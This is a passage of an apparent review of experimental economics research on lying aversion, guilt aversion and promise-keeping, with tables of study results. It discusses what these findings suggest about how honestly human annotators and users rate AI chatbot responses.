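The difference was starker in an experiment by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues that the review also covers. Participants stated which of two groups they belonged to, and the truth earned them and a stranger 10 cents each. In one version, a lie earned both of them 15 cents, and the vast majority lied. In another, a lie cost the participant one cent and tripled the stranger's payment to 30 cents, and the vast majority told the truth.

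#### Did the honest senders expect to be believed?

*Who never tells a lie?* (Vanberg, 2017) raised the problem that Sutter had found in Gneezy's game. Senders may tell the truth because they expect the receiver to distrust them. A receiver who hears "2" and suspects a trick will pick another number, and both players will get the higher amount.

Vanberg repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with 106 senders and then asked what they had expected. Thirty-two told the truth, close to the original share. Only 8 of these honest senders expected the receiver to believe them. The other 24 expected the receiver to pick a different number, and 19 of them said they had chosen their message to earn the most money. Vanberg estimates that between 6% and 16% of people showed a pure aversion to lying, depending on how one counts the doubtful cases. These estimates are rough because the senders weren't paid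 for accurate answers to the questions.

He then designed a game in which senders could expect receivers to trust them. Thirty-six students played eight rounds in fixed pairs, which the instructions called teams. Both members of a pair always earned the same amount, €6 or €12, and both knew this. Only the sender knew the number rolled and whether a right or a wrong guess by the receiver would pay more. Senders expected the receiver to follow their message more than 90% of the time. They told the truth whenever a right guess paid more and lied in all 72 cases where a wrong guess paid more.

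In the first round a wrong guess paid more, so the pairs began lying before they had any chance to agree on a code. This counts against the objection that a false number sent to a teammate is closer to a code than to a lie. Vanberg concludes that a pure aversion to lying is rare and may not exist. He suggests that people may still be committed to honesty as a rule but make exceptions when the rule plainly serves no purpose.

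This result matters for the die-roll task, where roughly 39% of Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's students seemed to be honest whatever they rolled. Vanberg suggests that those students may have thought a lie could harm the experimenter. If so, the lying cost in the earlier formula would include some reluctance to take the researchers' money. The experiments by Abeler and colleagues also leave this possibility open.

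Other evidence is less favourable to Vanberg. Cartwright and colleagues count 13 studies in which people could tell a lie that would help both sides. Ten found that a significant share of people were reluctant to do so, and three, including Vanberg's, did not. The count is weak evidence because the tasks differ so much. But Vanberg's criticism applies only to games in which a receiver can ignore the message, and in several of the ten studies the report alone determined the payments.

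### When a partner shares the gain

In studies of this second type, false reports are often more common when they also benefit someone else. Parra (2022), in *The impact of lying aversion and prosociality on cheating*, asked people online to think of one of five colours, draw a coloured card on the screen and report whether the two matched. Nobody else could know which colour they had in mind, but an honest group would report a match one time in five. Participants were guaranteed £2.50 if they claimed a match, and otherwise received 30p unless a partner's colours happened to match.

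In one group of 141 people, claiming a match also guaranteed the partner £2.50, and 52% claimed one. In another group of 140, the partner's payment depended only on the partner's own colours, and 39% claimed a match. After allowing for real matches, Parra estimates that 40% of people lied when lying also helped the partner and 24% when it helped only themselves. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. In Parra's model, the partner's benefit offsets part of a person's aversion to lying. It did not offset enough for most people, since about 60% of the first group stayed honest when a lie could have raised two people's pay more than eightfold.

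Lying was less common when both partners reported at the same time, so that neither knew whether the other would claim a match. Parra estimates that 28% lied, compared with 39% when one partner reported first. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak. If the difference is real, it suggests that a good intention is not enough and that people care whether their lie actually helps someone.

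People can lie more when someone else shares the gain, even if their own gain is smaller. Cartwright and colleagues describe an experiment by Wiltermuth (2011) in which people reported how many of 20 number puzzles they had solved. Five of the puzzles had no solution. Participants who earned 70 cents a puzzle for themselves claimed to have solved an average of 0.68 of the impossible ones. Those who earned 35 cents for themselves and 35 cents for another participant claimed an average of 1.14. If people were purely selfish, the second group should have lied less, because each lie earned them half as much. The benefit to another person seems to have given them an excuse to lie.

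### When someone else bears the loss

If people weigh effects on others, they should also lie less when an identifiable person loses by it. Outside Gneezy's game, the evidence for this is mixed. Nine studies in the review's table compared selfish lies with lies that helped both sides. Five found people more willing to tell the lie that helped both sides, and four found no such difference.

One of the four resembles the work of an evaluator. Rosaz and Villeval (2012) had supervisors mark another participant's work on a letter-counting task, and nobody checked the marks. Workers earned more for better marks, but supervisors earned most by reporting a medium performance. Supervisors made a false report in 37% of the 111 cases where it could raise both people's pay, and in 39% of the 74 cases where it could raise their own pay at the worker's expense. The comparison is imperfect because the amounts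 at stake differed from case to case, but the harm to the worker had no visible effect on how often supervisors lied.

Cartwright and colleagues used a simpler design with 92 students in Kent and 77 in Wuhan. One student guessed the results of ten coin tosses. Another tossed the coin in private and marked each guess right or wrong. In one version, each guess marked right paid both students, so the marker could help both by inflating the score. In the other, a guess marked right paid the guesser and a guess marked wrong paid the marker, so each time the marker falsely marked a guess wrong, money (50p in Kent) moved from the guesser to the marker.

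On average, markers reported about one more favourable toss than chance would give. None of those who could enrich both students claimed that all ten tosses were favourable. Reports were slightly more inflated in that version than in the one where the guesser lost, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments had only 30 to 62 people in each group, so they could rule out a large effect of harm but not a moderate one.

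These results do not necessarily contradict Gneezy's. In the coin task, the victim lost exactly what the liar gained, whereas Gneezy's senders lied least when the victim stood to lose ten times what the sender would gain. People may be willing to lie when the victim loses only as much as they gain, but reluctant when the victim loses far more.

Social preferences can also lead people to lie. Cabrales and co-authors found that some senders seemed to lie to stop the receiver from earning more than they did, even if lying cost them something. Kindness doesn't reliably lead to white lies either. In *Social preferences and lying aversion in children* (2015), children aged 7 to 14 with stronger social preferences deceived less, even when a lie would have helped others at no cost to themselves. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Gruber (2018) write in *Do altruists lie less?* that researchers know much about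 how people differ in social preferences and in lying aversion, but little about how the two are related within one person.

### Harm that is small, delayed or spread over many people

The senders in Gneezy's study knew that one receiver would lose $1 or $10 if the lie worked. A person rating a chatbot's replies cannot know which users a false rating will affect, or when, and the rating is one of thousands. None of these experiments tested lies with such diffuse effects, so any prediction about such cases is an inference.

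Whether concern for others deters false ratings depends largely on how people add up small losses. Suppose that a false rating would cost each of 100,000 future users a hundredth of a cent. The total is $10, as much as Gneezy's receivers stood to lose when only 17% of senders lied for a dollar. A rater who thought about the total might hesitate as those senders did, but raters seem more likely to picture one user and see no harm, because nothing on a rating form indicates the total. Parra's tentative finding about simultaneous reports also suggests that raters would give the harm less weight, if people discount a harm that might happen without them as they seem to discount such a benefit.

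If a rater doesn't consider the harm to users, only the lying cost and image concern remain as reasons to be honest. On Hurkens and Kartik's account, people who never lie, about half the population in Gneezy's data, would still report truthfully. Vanberg's account allows that even they might lie when it seems to hurt nobody.

The developer that pays for the ratings could count as a victim, as the experimenter perhaps did in the die-roll task. But Gneezy's theory implies that people lie more readily to a wealthier counterpart, such as an employer or an insurer, and large AI developers are wealthy. Some raters may also believe that a false rating would make the system safer or kinder. They would see it as a white lie, and caring more about other people might make them more willing to tell it.

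## The view that people tell the truth to avoid letting others down

People with social preferences care how much others get, while people who are averse to guilt care how that amount compares with what the others expected. A guilt-averse person may feel worse about taking $10 that a stranger had counted on than about taking $10 that the stranger never expected, although the stranger loses the same amount. On this view, lying feels bad because a listener who believes the lie comes to expect something and then doesn't get it. If so, a rater's honesty will depend on what they think someone expects of their ratings.

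### Simple guilt

Battigalli and Dufwenberg, in *Guilt in Games* (2007), set out the standard theory. By their definition, a player lets another down if the player's choice leaves the other with less money than they expected before the game began. For two players, simple guilt works like this:

value of an outcome = own payoff − g × shortfall.

The shortfall is what the other person expected minus what they get, or zero if they get at least what they expected. The guilt weight g is how much the player minds each dollar of shortfall. The full theory leaves out any shortfall the player could not have prevented. Players rarely know what the other person expects, so they rely on their own estimate of it, called a second-order belief.

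Suppose a woman with a guilt weight of 1.5 can keep $8 or split it equally with a man. If she thinks he expects $4, keeping everything is worth 8 − 1.5 × 4 = $2 to her and splitting is worth $4, so she splits the money. If she thinks he expects nothing, keeping everything is worth $8 to her, so she keeps it.

Ordinary game theory cannot represent her preferences, because it gives each player a fixed value for each outcome, and the value she puts on "he gets nothing" depends on what she thinks he was expecting. Battigalli and Dufwenberg therefore use psychological game theory, which Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced in 1989. In this framework, the value of an outcome can depend on beliefs, so a message that changes nobody's payments can still change what the speaker wants to do by changing what the listener expects.

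Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe guilt from blame, in which people feel guilty to the extent that others blame them for meaning to let them down. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has $2 and will see only how much she has left. Suppose both have a guilt weight of 1.5 and Cleo expects to keep her money. With simple guilt, neither steals, because a lone thief would gain $2 but suffer guilt worth $3. With guilt from blame, a lone thief would feel less guilt because Cleo can't tell who took the money. If she suspects Ann and Bob equally, the thief's guilt is worth only $1.50, which is less than the $2 gained, so stealing is worthwhile.

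### A game about trust

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested simple guilt at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In their game, player A decides whether to enter a partnership with player B. If A does, B decides whether to roll a die. Rolling costs B $4 and usually benefits A.

| Choices | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | $5 | $5 |
| A goes in, B doesn't roll | $0 | $14 |
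| A goes in, B rolls | $12 if the die shows 2 to 6, $0 if it shows 1 | $10 |

A purely selfish B never rolls. If A foresees this, A stays out, and both get $5 when they could have averaged $10 each. If A goes in and gets nothing, A never learns whether B refused to roll or rolled a 1.

In some sessions, each B could first write A a message in any words they liked. In others, A could write to B, or neither could write. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran the game with a payoff of $7 each if A stayed out, which made trusting B less attractive. Each version had between 42 and 49 pairs.

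| Payment for staying out | Messages | A went in | B rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | None | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | From B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | From A | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | None | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | From B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from B clearly increased both trust and cooperation. Messages from A made no significant difference.

After everyone had chosen, the researchers asked each A to guess what share of Bs had rolled. They asked each B to estimate the average guess of the As who had gone in, which gave a rough measure of B's second-order belief. A guess within five percentage points earned $5. In all five versions, Bs who rolled gave higher estimates on average than Bs who didn't. In the version with messages from B and $5 for staying out, Bs who rolled gave an average estimate of 73%, compared with 45% for those who didn't.

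The guilt formula predicts this pattern. Let t be the chance of a roll that B thinks A expects. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so B thinks A expects to earn 10t. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing, and the outcome is worth 14 − g × 10t to B. Rolling is worth 10. B therefore rolls if

14 − 10gt < 10, which means t > 0.4 / g.

A B with a guilt weight of 1 rolls if they think A puts the chance of a roll above 40%. With a weight of 0.5, the threshold is 80%. With a weight below 0.4, B won't roll even if they think A is certain they will. In the $5 version, allowing messages from B raised B's average second-order belief from 46% to 64%. For someone with a weight of 0.7, whose threshold is 57%, that increase would be enough to make them roll.

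Promises mattered most. Across the two versions with messages from B, 48 of 91 Bs promised to roll. Of these, 79% did so, compared with 33% of the others. Charness and Dufwenberg suggest that a promise can lead B to roll because A comes to expect it, and B knows this and would feel guilty about not rolling. But the Bs who promised estimated A's expectation of a roll at only 63% on average, compared with 55% for the others. This eight-point difference seems too small to explain the gap in behaviour, unless many Bs were close to their thresholds.

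A fixed aversion to lying could also explain why people kept their promises. Charness and Dufwenberg reply that it cannot explain why 44% of Bs rolled when they could not send messages and so could not lie, and that it does not predict any link between rolling and second-order beliefs. They also compared Bs who could send messages with Bs who could only receive them, and found no significant difference in rolling after controlling for beliefs. That comparison covered only 88 people and was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable aversion to lying.

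### Gneezy's senders and the poker table

In explaining the sender-receiver game, Gneezy assumes that people become less sensitive to the receiver's loss as the amounts grow. If they do, guilt could be a reason.

Battigalli and colleagues point out that a loss causes guilt only to the extent that it disappoints the receiver, who doesn't know what the options pay. Suppose a sender thinks the receiver's expectation is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $20. A receiver who gets $15 will be disappointed only if they expected more, and their disappointment averages 63 cents. For a receiver who gets $5, it averages $5.63. The drop from $15 to $5 therefore adds $5 of disappointment, half of the $10 lost. A drop from $6 to $5 adds about 73 cents, nearly three quarters of the $1 lost.

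A sender lies if the gain exceeds the guilt weight times the added disappointment. In this example, that gives the following thresholds:

| Sender's gain | Receiver's loss | Added disappointment | Sender lies if guilt weight is below | Share who lied in Gneezy's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $0.73 | 1.4 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | $5.00 | 0.2 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | $5.00 | 2.0 | 52% |

The higher the threshold, the more people fall below it, so the theory ranks the three versions correctly. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the ranking does not depend on these particular numbers. They assume that senders mostly expect receivers to trust them, that receivers' expectations could be anywhere in a range that extends beyond $15, and that a given payment would disappoint trusting and distrustful receivers equally.

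A correct ranking of three numbers is modest support, since Gneezy's own theory can produce it too. Guilt from blame fits the results less well, because it predicts the same rate of lying in every version. The receiver never learns which payoffs the sender faced, so the blame would not vary. Battigalli and colleagues also accept that some people dislike lying itself, which they use to help explain why Gneezy's participants were less willing to lie for the money than to take it openly.

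The theory also implies that a lie causes no guilt if nobody expects the truth. Battigalli and colleagues take an example from the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who won a hand without showing his cards and then lied about them to an opponent, Johnny Chan. Hellmuth wrote that he never lies outside poker but considers this kind of lie part of bluffing. Chan presumably knew not to believe him, so the lie didn't leave Chan with less than he expected. A fixed aversion to lying would apply to this lie as much as to any other. Someone who believes in such an aversion could answer that poker players don't consider table talk sincere, so they don't consider it lying.

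### Keeping a promise to a particular person

In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, a promise from B raises A's expectations and also commits B to keeping his or her word. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these effects by switching partners after players had made their promises.

In Vanberg's experiment, 192 students in Jena played eight rounds, each with a new partner. The partners first exchanged short messages without knowing which of them would decide. A computer then chose one of them to decide whether to roll, for the same amounts as in Santa Barbara but in euros. In half of the pairs, the computer also replaced the other player with someone from another pair. The person deciding knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation. The new partner didn't know, and so expected as much as if they were still playing with the person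 they had talked to.

If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing someone, they should be as likely to keep a promise that someone else made to their partner as one they made themselves. Among students who had promised to roll, 73% did so for the person they had promised. Only 54% rolled when they were switched to a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, though they thought this partner expected nearly as much. When the new partner had received no promise, 52% rolled. Someone else's promise made students think the new partner expected more, but it had almost no effect on what they did.

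Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their word for its own sake. He added that they may still be trying to avoid guilt. If so, the dispute is about whether guilt comes from disappointing an expectation or from failing to meet an obligation. This result is consistent with his later doubts about a pure aversion to lying. The students who lied in his Heidelberg experiment were helping a teammate, whereas breaking a promise in Jena took money from the person to whom the promise was made.

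### Telling players what their partner expects

Another objection is that the link between second-order beliefs and rolling may arise because players who intend to roll assume that others expect them to. In that case, their intentions shape their beliefs rather than the other way round. Psychologists call the tendency to assume that others think as we do the false consensus effect.

In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2007; journal version 2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues removed this possibility by telling players what their partners actually expected. The partners could earn money for an accurate guess and didn't know that the researchers would pass it on, so they had no reason to exaggerate. If people are averse to guilt, those whose partners expect more should be more generous.

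| Experiment | Decision | Pairs | Correlation between partner's expectation and generosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | How much of 120 kronor to give to a stranger | 84 | −0.075 |
| Bergen | How much of 250 kroner to return to a partner who had given up 50 | 88 | 0.085 |
| Bergen | Whether to roll in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, without messages | 44 | −0.071 |

All three correlations are close to zero. In the last experiment, players who rolled had seen an average expectation of 42%, and players who didn't had seen 46%. The students weren't simply selfish, since those in Stockholm gave away 24% of their money on average. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that if Scandinavian students are averse to guilt at all, the effect is small.

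The experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect, and both results from Bergen are compatible with a true correlation of 0.2. The experiments also included no messages between players, so they show little about whether people feel guilty for disappointing an expectation they raised themselves with a promise or a lie.

The method may also have hidden some guilt. *A note on testing guilt aversion* (Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens, 2017) compared three ways of measuring guilt aversion. When players learned that their partner expected nothing, they were 43 to 65 percentage points more likely to make the kind choice than under the other two methods. They may have felt sorry for their partner. Extra kindness towards partners who expect little would make generosity appear unrelated to expectations.

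The relationship may also be curved. *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* (Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval, 2023) cites three studies in which people shared less with those who seemed to expect very little or very much. This conflicts with the finding that people are kinder to those who expect nothing, but such a curve could also produce a correlation near zero.

### Printed promises

In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg ran the $5 version of their game with 48 new pairs. This time B could send only a blank sheet or a sheet with the printed words "I promise to choose Roll". If people have a fixed aversion to breaking their word, they should be as likely to keep a printed promise as one they wrote themselves. If they instead dislike disappointing others, they should be less likely to keep the printed one, provided that A finds it less convincing.

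The As found a printed promise less convincing than one in B's own words. Of those who received a printed promise, 56% went in, about the same share as when no messages were possible, compared with 92% of those who received a personal one. On average, the As with a printed promise thought 50% of Bs would roll, while those with a personal promise thought 66% would.

The evidence on whether people kept their promises is weaker. Of the Bs who sent a printed promise, 61% kept it, compared with 75% of those who wrote their own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who wrote their own may also have been more trustworthy to begin with, since only 24 of the 42 Bs who could write freely made a promise, while 41 of 48 sent the printed one. After considering the work of Vanberg and of Ellingsen and colleagues, Charness and Dufwenberg concluded that guilt aversion and lying aversion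 are both real and that neither is the whole explanation.

### Switching partners in the original game

Vanberg had switched his students' partners, but he had also changed the game. The students sent messages back and forth, and either might end up making the decision, so they could agree that whoever got to decide would roll. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, suspected that he had measured loyalty to such informal agreements. They added partner-switching to the original game, in which only B writes and only B can roll, and ran it for ten rounds with 226 students in Rome.

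The table shows how players who had promised to roll behaved in the two experiments, and what chance of rolling they thought their final partner expected:

| Final partner | Jena: expected chance | Jena: rolled | Rome: expected chance | Rome: rolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 80% | 73% | 70% | 74% |
| A new partner with someone else's promise | 76% | 54% | 67% | 70% |
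| A new partner with no promise | 62% | 52% | 54% | 59% |

In the Rome experiment, players honoured other people's promises almost as often as their own, and were significantly less likely to roll for a partner who had received no promise. Guilt aversion predicts this pattern, but Vanberg found the opposite.

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that people may keep informal agreements out of loyalty and one-sided promises out of guilt. An earlier experiment by the same team and Francesco Passarelli is consistent with this. It stayed close to Vanberg's game but varied the chance of a switch, and its results mostly agreed with his. Still, the experiments in Jena and Rome were not designed to be compared directly, and the students may have differed in culture as well as in the game they played.

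Expectations don't fully explain players' behavior in the Rome experiment either. Players who had promised to roll, but were then paired with a new partner who had received no promise, thought this partner expected a 54% chance of a roll. Players who had made no promise and kept their original partner thought that partner expected a 55% chance. Yet 59% of the first group rolled, compared with 29% of the second. Promising may create an obligation that carries over to other people, or people who make promises may already be kinder or more prone to guilt.

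### People who are prone to guilt

If guilt drives cooperation, people who feel guilty easily should cooperate more. Bracht and Regner (2011), in *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, tested this with 384 students in Jena. A week before playing Charness and Dufwenberg's game, the students filled out a questionnaire in which they imagined doing something wrong and rated how likely they were to react in various ways.

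Guilt-prone students were more likely to roll, even after Bracht and Regner controlled for promises and second-order beliefs. The clearest predictor was a tendency to feel bad about one's own behaviour after a private misdeed. Proneness to shame did not predict rolling. Players also cooperated about 10% more when A would learn what they had done. This fits guilt from blame, but concern about their image would have the same effect.

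These results show that guilt matters, but not what causes it. Guilt-prone people might roll because they dislike disappointing A, or because they would feel guilty about harming anyone or breaking any promise. The guilt formula multiplies the weight by the expectation, so guilt-prone people should respond more strongly than others to what A expects. But Bracht and Regner found that adding guilt-proneness and expectations fitted their data as well as multiplying them.

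Attanasi and colleagues' experiment suggests that guilt can arise even when the person with the expectation has no money at stake. In their games with three players, A, B and C, A could hand B some money, and B could keep most of it or pass it all on. Depending on the game, the money came from A or C, and what B passed on went to A or C. B could choose differently depending on what one of the other players expected. The researchers classified 26% of Bs as averse to guilt. This share did not differ significantly between the games, even when the player whose expectations B could respond to neither supplied the money nor stood to receive any.

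Under Battigalli and Dufwenberg's definition, disappointing someone who loses nothing as a result should cause no guilt. Attanasi and colleagues infer that people respond to what others expect them to do, regardless of who gains or loses.

### What an annotator would have to believe

Simple guilt keeps an annotator honest only if the annotator thinks that the company requesting the ratings expects good ones, and that a bad rating will leave it with less than it expected. Suppose a careful comparison is worth $1 to the company and a random click is worth nothing, but clicking at random saves the annotator 30 cents' worth of effort. With a guilt weight of 0.5, the annotator will take care only if they think the company puts the chance of a careful comparison above 60%.

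Annotators may doubt that companies expect so much. A company that hides test questions among the tasks, or buys several ratings of every answer, could seem to expect careless work. Annotators who believe this could click at random and feel that they had let nobody down, as Hellmuth presumably felt at the poker table. They might also think that a bad rating makes no difference if other people rate the same answer. If the company can't tell whose rating was bad, guilt from blame also weakens, as it did for Ann and Bob.

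Annotators might take more care if they told a project manager, in their own words, that they would read every answer. Vanberg's theory and the guilt theory both predict this, because the annotators would have given their word and raised the manager's expectations. Standard contract terms or an honesty oath are closer to a printed promise, which did little to raise expectations in Santa Barbara. If Attanasi and colleagues are right, a personal promise would have the same effect whether or not the manager's pay depended on the ratings.

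Users who rate replies have less reason to feel guilty. They have usually promised nothing and may not think anyone expects anything of their ratings. Future users may expect good answers, but a person who gives a misleading thumbs-up would feel simple guilt only if they believed this one rating would make somebody's answer worse than expected.

Guilt can also discourage honesty. An annotator who believes that a company expects its new model to win a comparison might feel bad about reporting that it lost. The theory predicts that people will try to do what they think others expect, which produces honest ratings only if they think others expect honesty.

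None of these experiments on guilt recruited annotators or asked what annotators think a company or a user expects of them. Researchers could adapt Charness and Dufwenberg's method by asking companies what share of ratings they expect to be careful, and paying annotators for guessing the answer correctly. A link between high guesses and careful work would not show that annotators' beliefs about expectations make them careful, because careful annotators may assume that everyone expects care. Researchers would also need to change those beliefs, for example by truthfully telling some annotators that their client has high expectations and leaving others to guess.

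## Whether higher rewards and a lower risk of exposure increase lying

The 90 studies that Abeler and colleagues collected show almost no increase in lying as rewards rise. If money can outweigh people's aversion to lying, larger rewards should produce more liars. Suppose the smallest gain for which each person would lie is spread evenly between $0 and $20, ignoring any concern about looking dishonest. Then 5% of people would lie for $1, half would lie for $10, and everyone would lie for $20.

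A user who clicks a thumbs-up on an AI's response has nothing at stake, while an evaluator can have a contract at stake. If larger rewards produce more lies, the evaluator's report deserves more suspicion. Experiments disagree on whether they do, and much of the disagreement seems to depend on who could find out about the lie.

### A 500-fold increase in pay

In *High stakes*, Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues (2018) had 2,015 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, play ten rounds of a coin-toss game and report their wins. Nobody could check any single report. The most a participant could earn was $0.10, $0.50, $5 or $50, depending on the group, and a lottery then decided who received their winnings.

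The number of reported wins rose by less than 5% as the top reward rose 500-fold, according to Rahwan's thesis *Dishonesty* (2022), which reprints the study. That is less than half a win in ten rounds. The rise was statistically significant, so the money had some effect, but the rise would have been far larger if each person had a fixed aversion to lying and its strength varied evenly between people.

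A study by Rahwan and colleagues gives weak evidence against the possibility that the discomfort of lying grows with the gain. When asked after the game how moral they felt, participants in all four groups gave the same answers on average. The evidence is weak because most participants lied little or not at all, so they had no reason to feel worse when more money was on offer.

The follow-up survey also raises a doubt about what the lying cost measures. The 169 people whom Rahwan and colleagues classed as maximal cheaters had described themselves as less prone to guilt than others. A day after the game, they felt less moral than they had straight after it, and no other group showed a significant drop. If the maximal cheaters didn't foresee feeling worse later, that feeling can't have discouraged them from lying.

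In another experiment, Rahwan varied who received the money. In the Asia-Pacific region, 1,178 bankers reported coin tosses worth about $14 each. Some could win a shopping voucher, and others a donation to a charity associated with their bank. The donation would not carry their name, and they would never learn whether they had won it. The two groups were about equally honest. Rahwan treats the donation as a personal reward of zero, which makes this further evidence that money matters little. But some bankers may have cared about the charity and seen a false report as a white lie.

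### The mind game

In the usual die-roll task, the die shows a number before anyone reports it. A nervous participant might imagine a hidden camera. The mind game removes this possibility:

1. The participant thinks of a number from 1 to 6 and tells nobody.
2. The participant rolls a die, and it doesn't matter who sees the result.
3. The participant says whether the two numbers match.
4. A participant who claims a match receives the reward.

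As in Parra's colour-matching task, researchers can estimate how many people lied, here by comparing the share of claimed matches with the one in six expected by chance. They can never prove that a particular person lied, because only that person knows the number.

Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) ran a version of the mind game in a laboratory, with rewards from $1 to $50. According to Rahwan, participants lied more when the reward was higher. If people worry more about exposure when they take more money, that worry could cancel out the attraction of a larger reward in the ordinary die-roll task, but not in the mind game, which removes the worry.

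But the mind game doesn't make a false claim more believable. An observer who knows the odds should find a claimed match just as suspicious as a reported 6 on an ordinary die. The image cost in the earlier formula depends on suspicion, so it is the same in both cases. If people do lie more readily in the mind game, they must care about whether a lie can be proved as well as about suspicion.

Rahwan and colleagues also used a mind game, so their result is harder to explain this way. Their participants, however, played ten rounds. An honest player wins all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, so a claim of ten wins strongly suggests a lie. Smaller lies were still safe. Honest players win seven or more rounds about 17% of the time, so someone who had won five could have claimed seven without attracting much notice. With $50 at stake, the two extra wins were worth about $10 to anyone the lottery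 picked. If most players had added two wins, the average would have risen much more than it did.

The experiments also differed in their setting and in the use of a lottery, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Repetition would be the most relevant difference for annotators, because a company can notice that the same person chose the longer answer 300 times in a row, even if it can't prove that they misreported a preference between two answers.

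### Opposite responses to the same reward

Average lying may barely change as rewards rise, even if individuals respond strongly, because some lie more and others lie less. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) ran two experiments in which each person made many die-roll reports for different rewards, some above €100, so they could see how the same person responded as the reward grew. They describe four types of people: brazen liars, who cheated for practically any reward; honest individuals, who didn't cheat even for large ones; corruptible individuals, who cheated more as the reward rose; and "small sinners", who tended to cheat less as it rose.

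Different lying costs could produce all four types. In this illustration, each person can gain either €3 or €12 by lying and lies if the gain exceeds the discomfort:

| Type | Discomfort of lying | Gain of €3 | Gain of €12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazen liar | None | Lies | Lies |
| Honest individual | More than any gain on offer | Honest | Honest |
| Corruptible individual | €5 for any lie | Honest | Lies |
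| Small sinner | €0.10 × the gain squared | Lies (discomfort €0.90) | Honest (discomfort €14.40) |

Suppose a group has equal numbers of small sinners, who would lie for €3 but not for €12, and corruptible individuals, who would lie for €12 but not for €3. The same number of people would lie for each reward, so an experiment that offered each person only one reward would show no effect of reward size, even though the reward changed who lied.

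Hurkens and Kartik's two-type account, in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they benefit, covers only the first two rows. Hilbig and Thielmann's other two types are evidence against it. Corruptible individuals also fit the ordinary idea that people dislike lying but will do it for enough money, and rewards of a few dollars may have been too small to tempt them.

### Very high pay and visible lies

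Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) found in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* that lying fell when the pay was highest. In a laboratory in Rennes, they asked 560 participants to open boxes on a screen, each hiding a number from 1 to 6, and to report the number in the first box they had opened. Participants did this for 20 rounds, and higher reports paid more. The computer recorded which box they had opened first, so the researchers could see every lie. The instructions promised anonymity and said that mistakes would not be punished.

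Some participants also learned after each round how honest the other members of their group had been. The middle column covers only those who did not:

| Pay for a report | Lying rate without information about others | People who never lied (all groups) |
|---|---|---|
| €0.10 to €0.60 | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| €1 to €6 | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| €4 to €24 | 20.0% | 48.1% |

Raising pay tenfold did not change how much participants lied, but raising it a further fourfold cut lying by more than a third. The drop was similar among participants who received information about others.

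Honest reports also earned more at the top level of pay. Someone who opened a 5 could earn €20 without lying and may not have cared much about another €4. If that explained the result, very high pay should have had the most effect on people who had opened high numbers. Le Maux and colleagues found that people who had opened a 1 lied more often than those who had opened a 5, but the gap was much the same at every level of pay, at 28 to 35 percentage points. They concluded that people's aversion to lying must have risen with the pay.

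The study did not establish why honesty rose with pay. People may be more embarrassed to take a large sum dishonestly when a researcher can see the lie. They may also be reluctant to cost a researcher so much money, or feel grateful for a generous offer. Embarrassment could explain the contrast with the mind game, in which nobody could see the lies and higher pay increased lying. Lying became more common with practice at every level of pay. Among participants who received no information, it rose by 8 to 11 percentage points between the first five rounds and the last five, but the gap between the lowest and the highest pay barely changed.

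### When the reward comes at someone's expense

Larger rewards have a clearer effect in sender-receiver games. Le Maux and colleagues cite several studies in which senders lied more when they could gain more money. They also cite a meta-analysis by Gerlach and colleagues (2019), which found that higher pay increased dishonesty in these games but not in tasks like the die roll. Le Maux and colleagues point out that a lie in these games also changes how much the liar has compared with the other player, so both concern for others and aversion to lying affect the result.

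In Gneezy's experiment, when the receiver stood to lose $10, raising the sender's gain from $1 to $10 raised lying from 17% to 52%. It also raised the share of people who would openly choose to gain at the receiver's expense from 42% to about 90%. If the same proportion of those people (about 40%) had been willing to lie for the money in both cases, lying would still have risen to about 36%. So more than half of the increase could have come from people who were reluctant to hurt the receiver for $1 but willing to do so for $10.

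Higher rewards have little room to increase lying in a die-roll task. Most people want the top payment whether it is large or small, and most of the Zurich students who had no die took it. People who still refuse to lie object to lying itself or to looking like liars, and more money does not seem to overcome those objections easily.

The victim's loss can also grow with the reward, as it does when someone keeps a lost wallet with more money in it. In a field study by Cohn and colleagues (2019) that Le Maux and colleagues mention, people were more likely to return a lost wallet if it held more money.

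### Reporting to a machine

The audience may affect lying more than the size of the reward does. In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home. Each reported win earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2). The students reported their results through Skype or an online form, with the same wording but different audiences. The last column below estimates lying with the same arithmetic as Hugh-Jones's formula.

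| Students reported to | Wins claimed in 2013 | Wins claimed in 2014 | Estimated share of losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, by voice | 53.5% | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| A person, by text | 55.9% | not tested | 11.8% |
| A recorded voice | not tested | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| An online form | 62.0% | 61.3% | 23.4% |

Students cheated about three times as much on the form as on a call with a person. They cheated almost as much with recorded messages in the experimenters' own voices as on the form, so a person's presence seems to reduce cheating more than the sound of a voice does.

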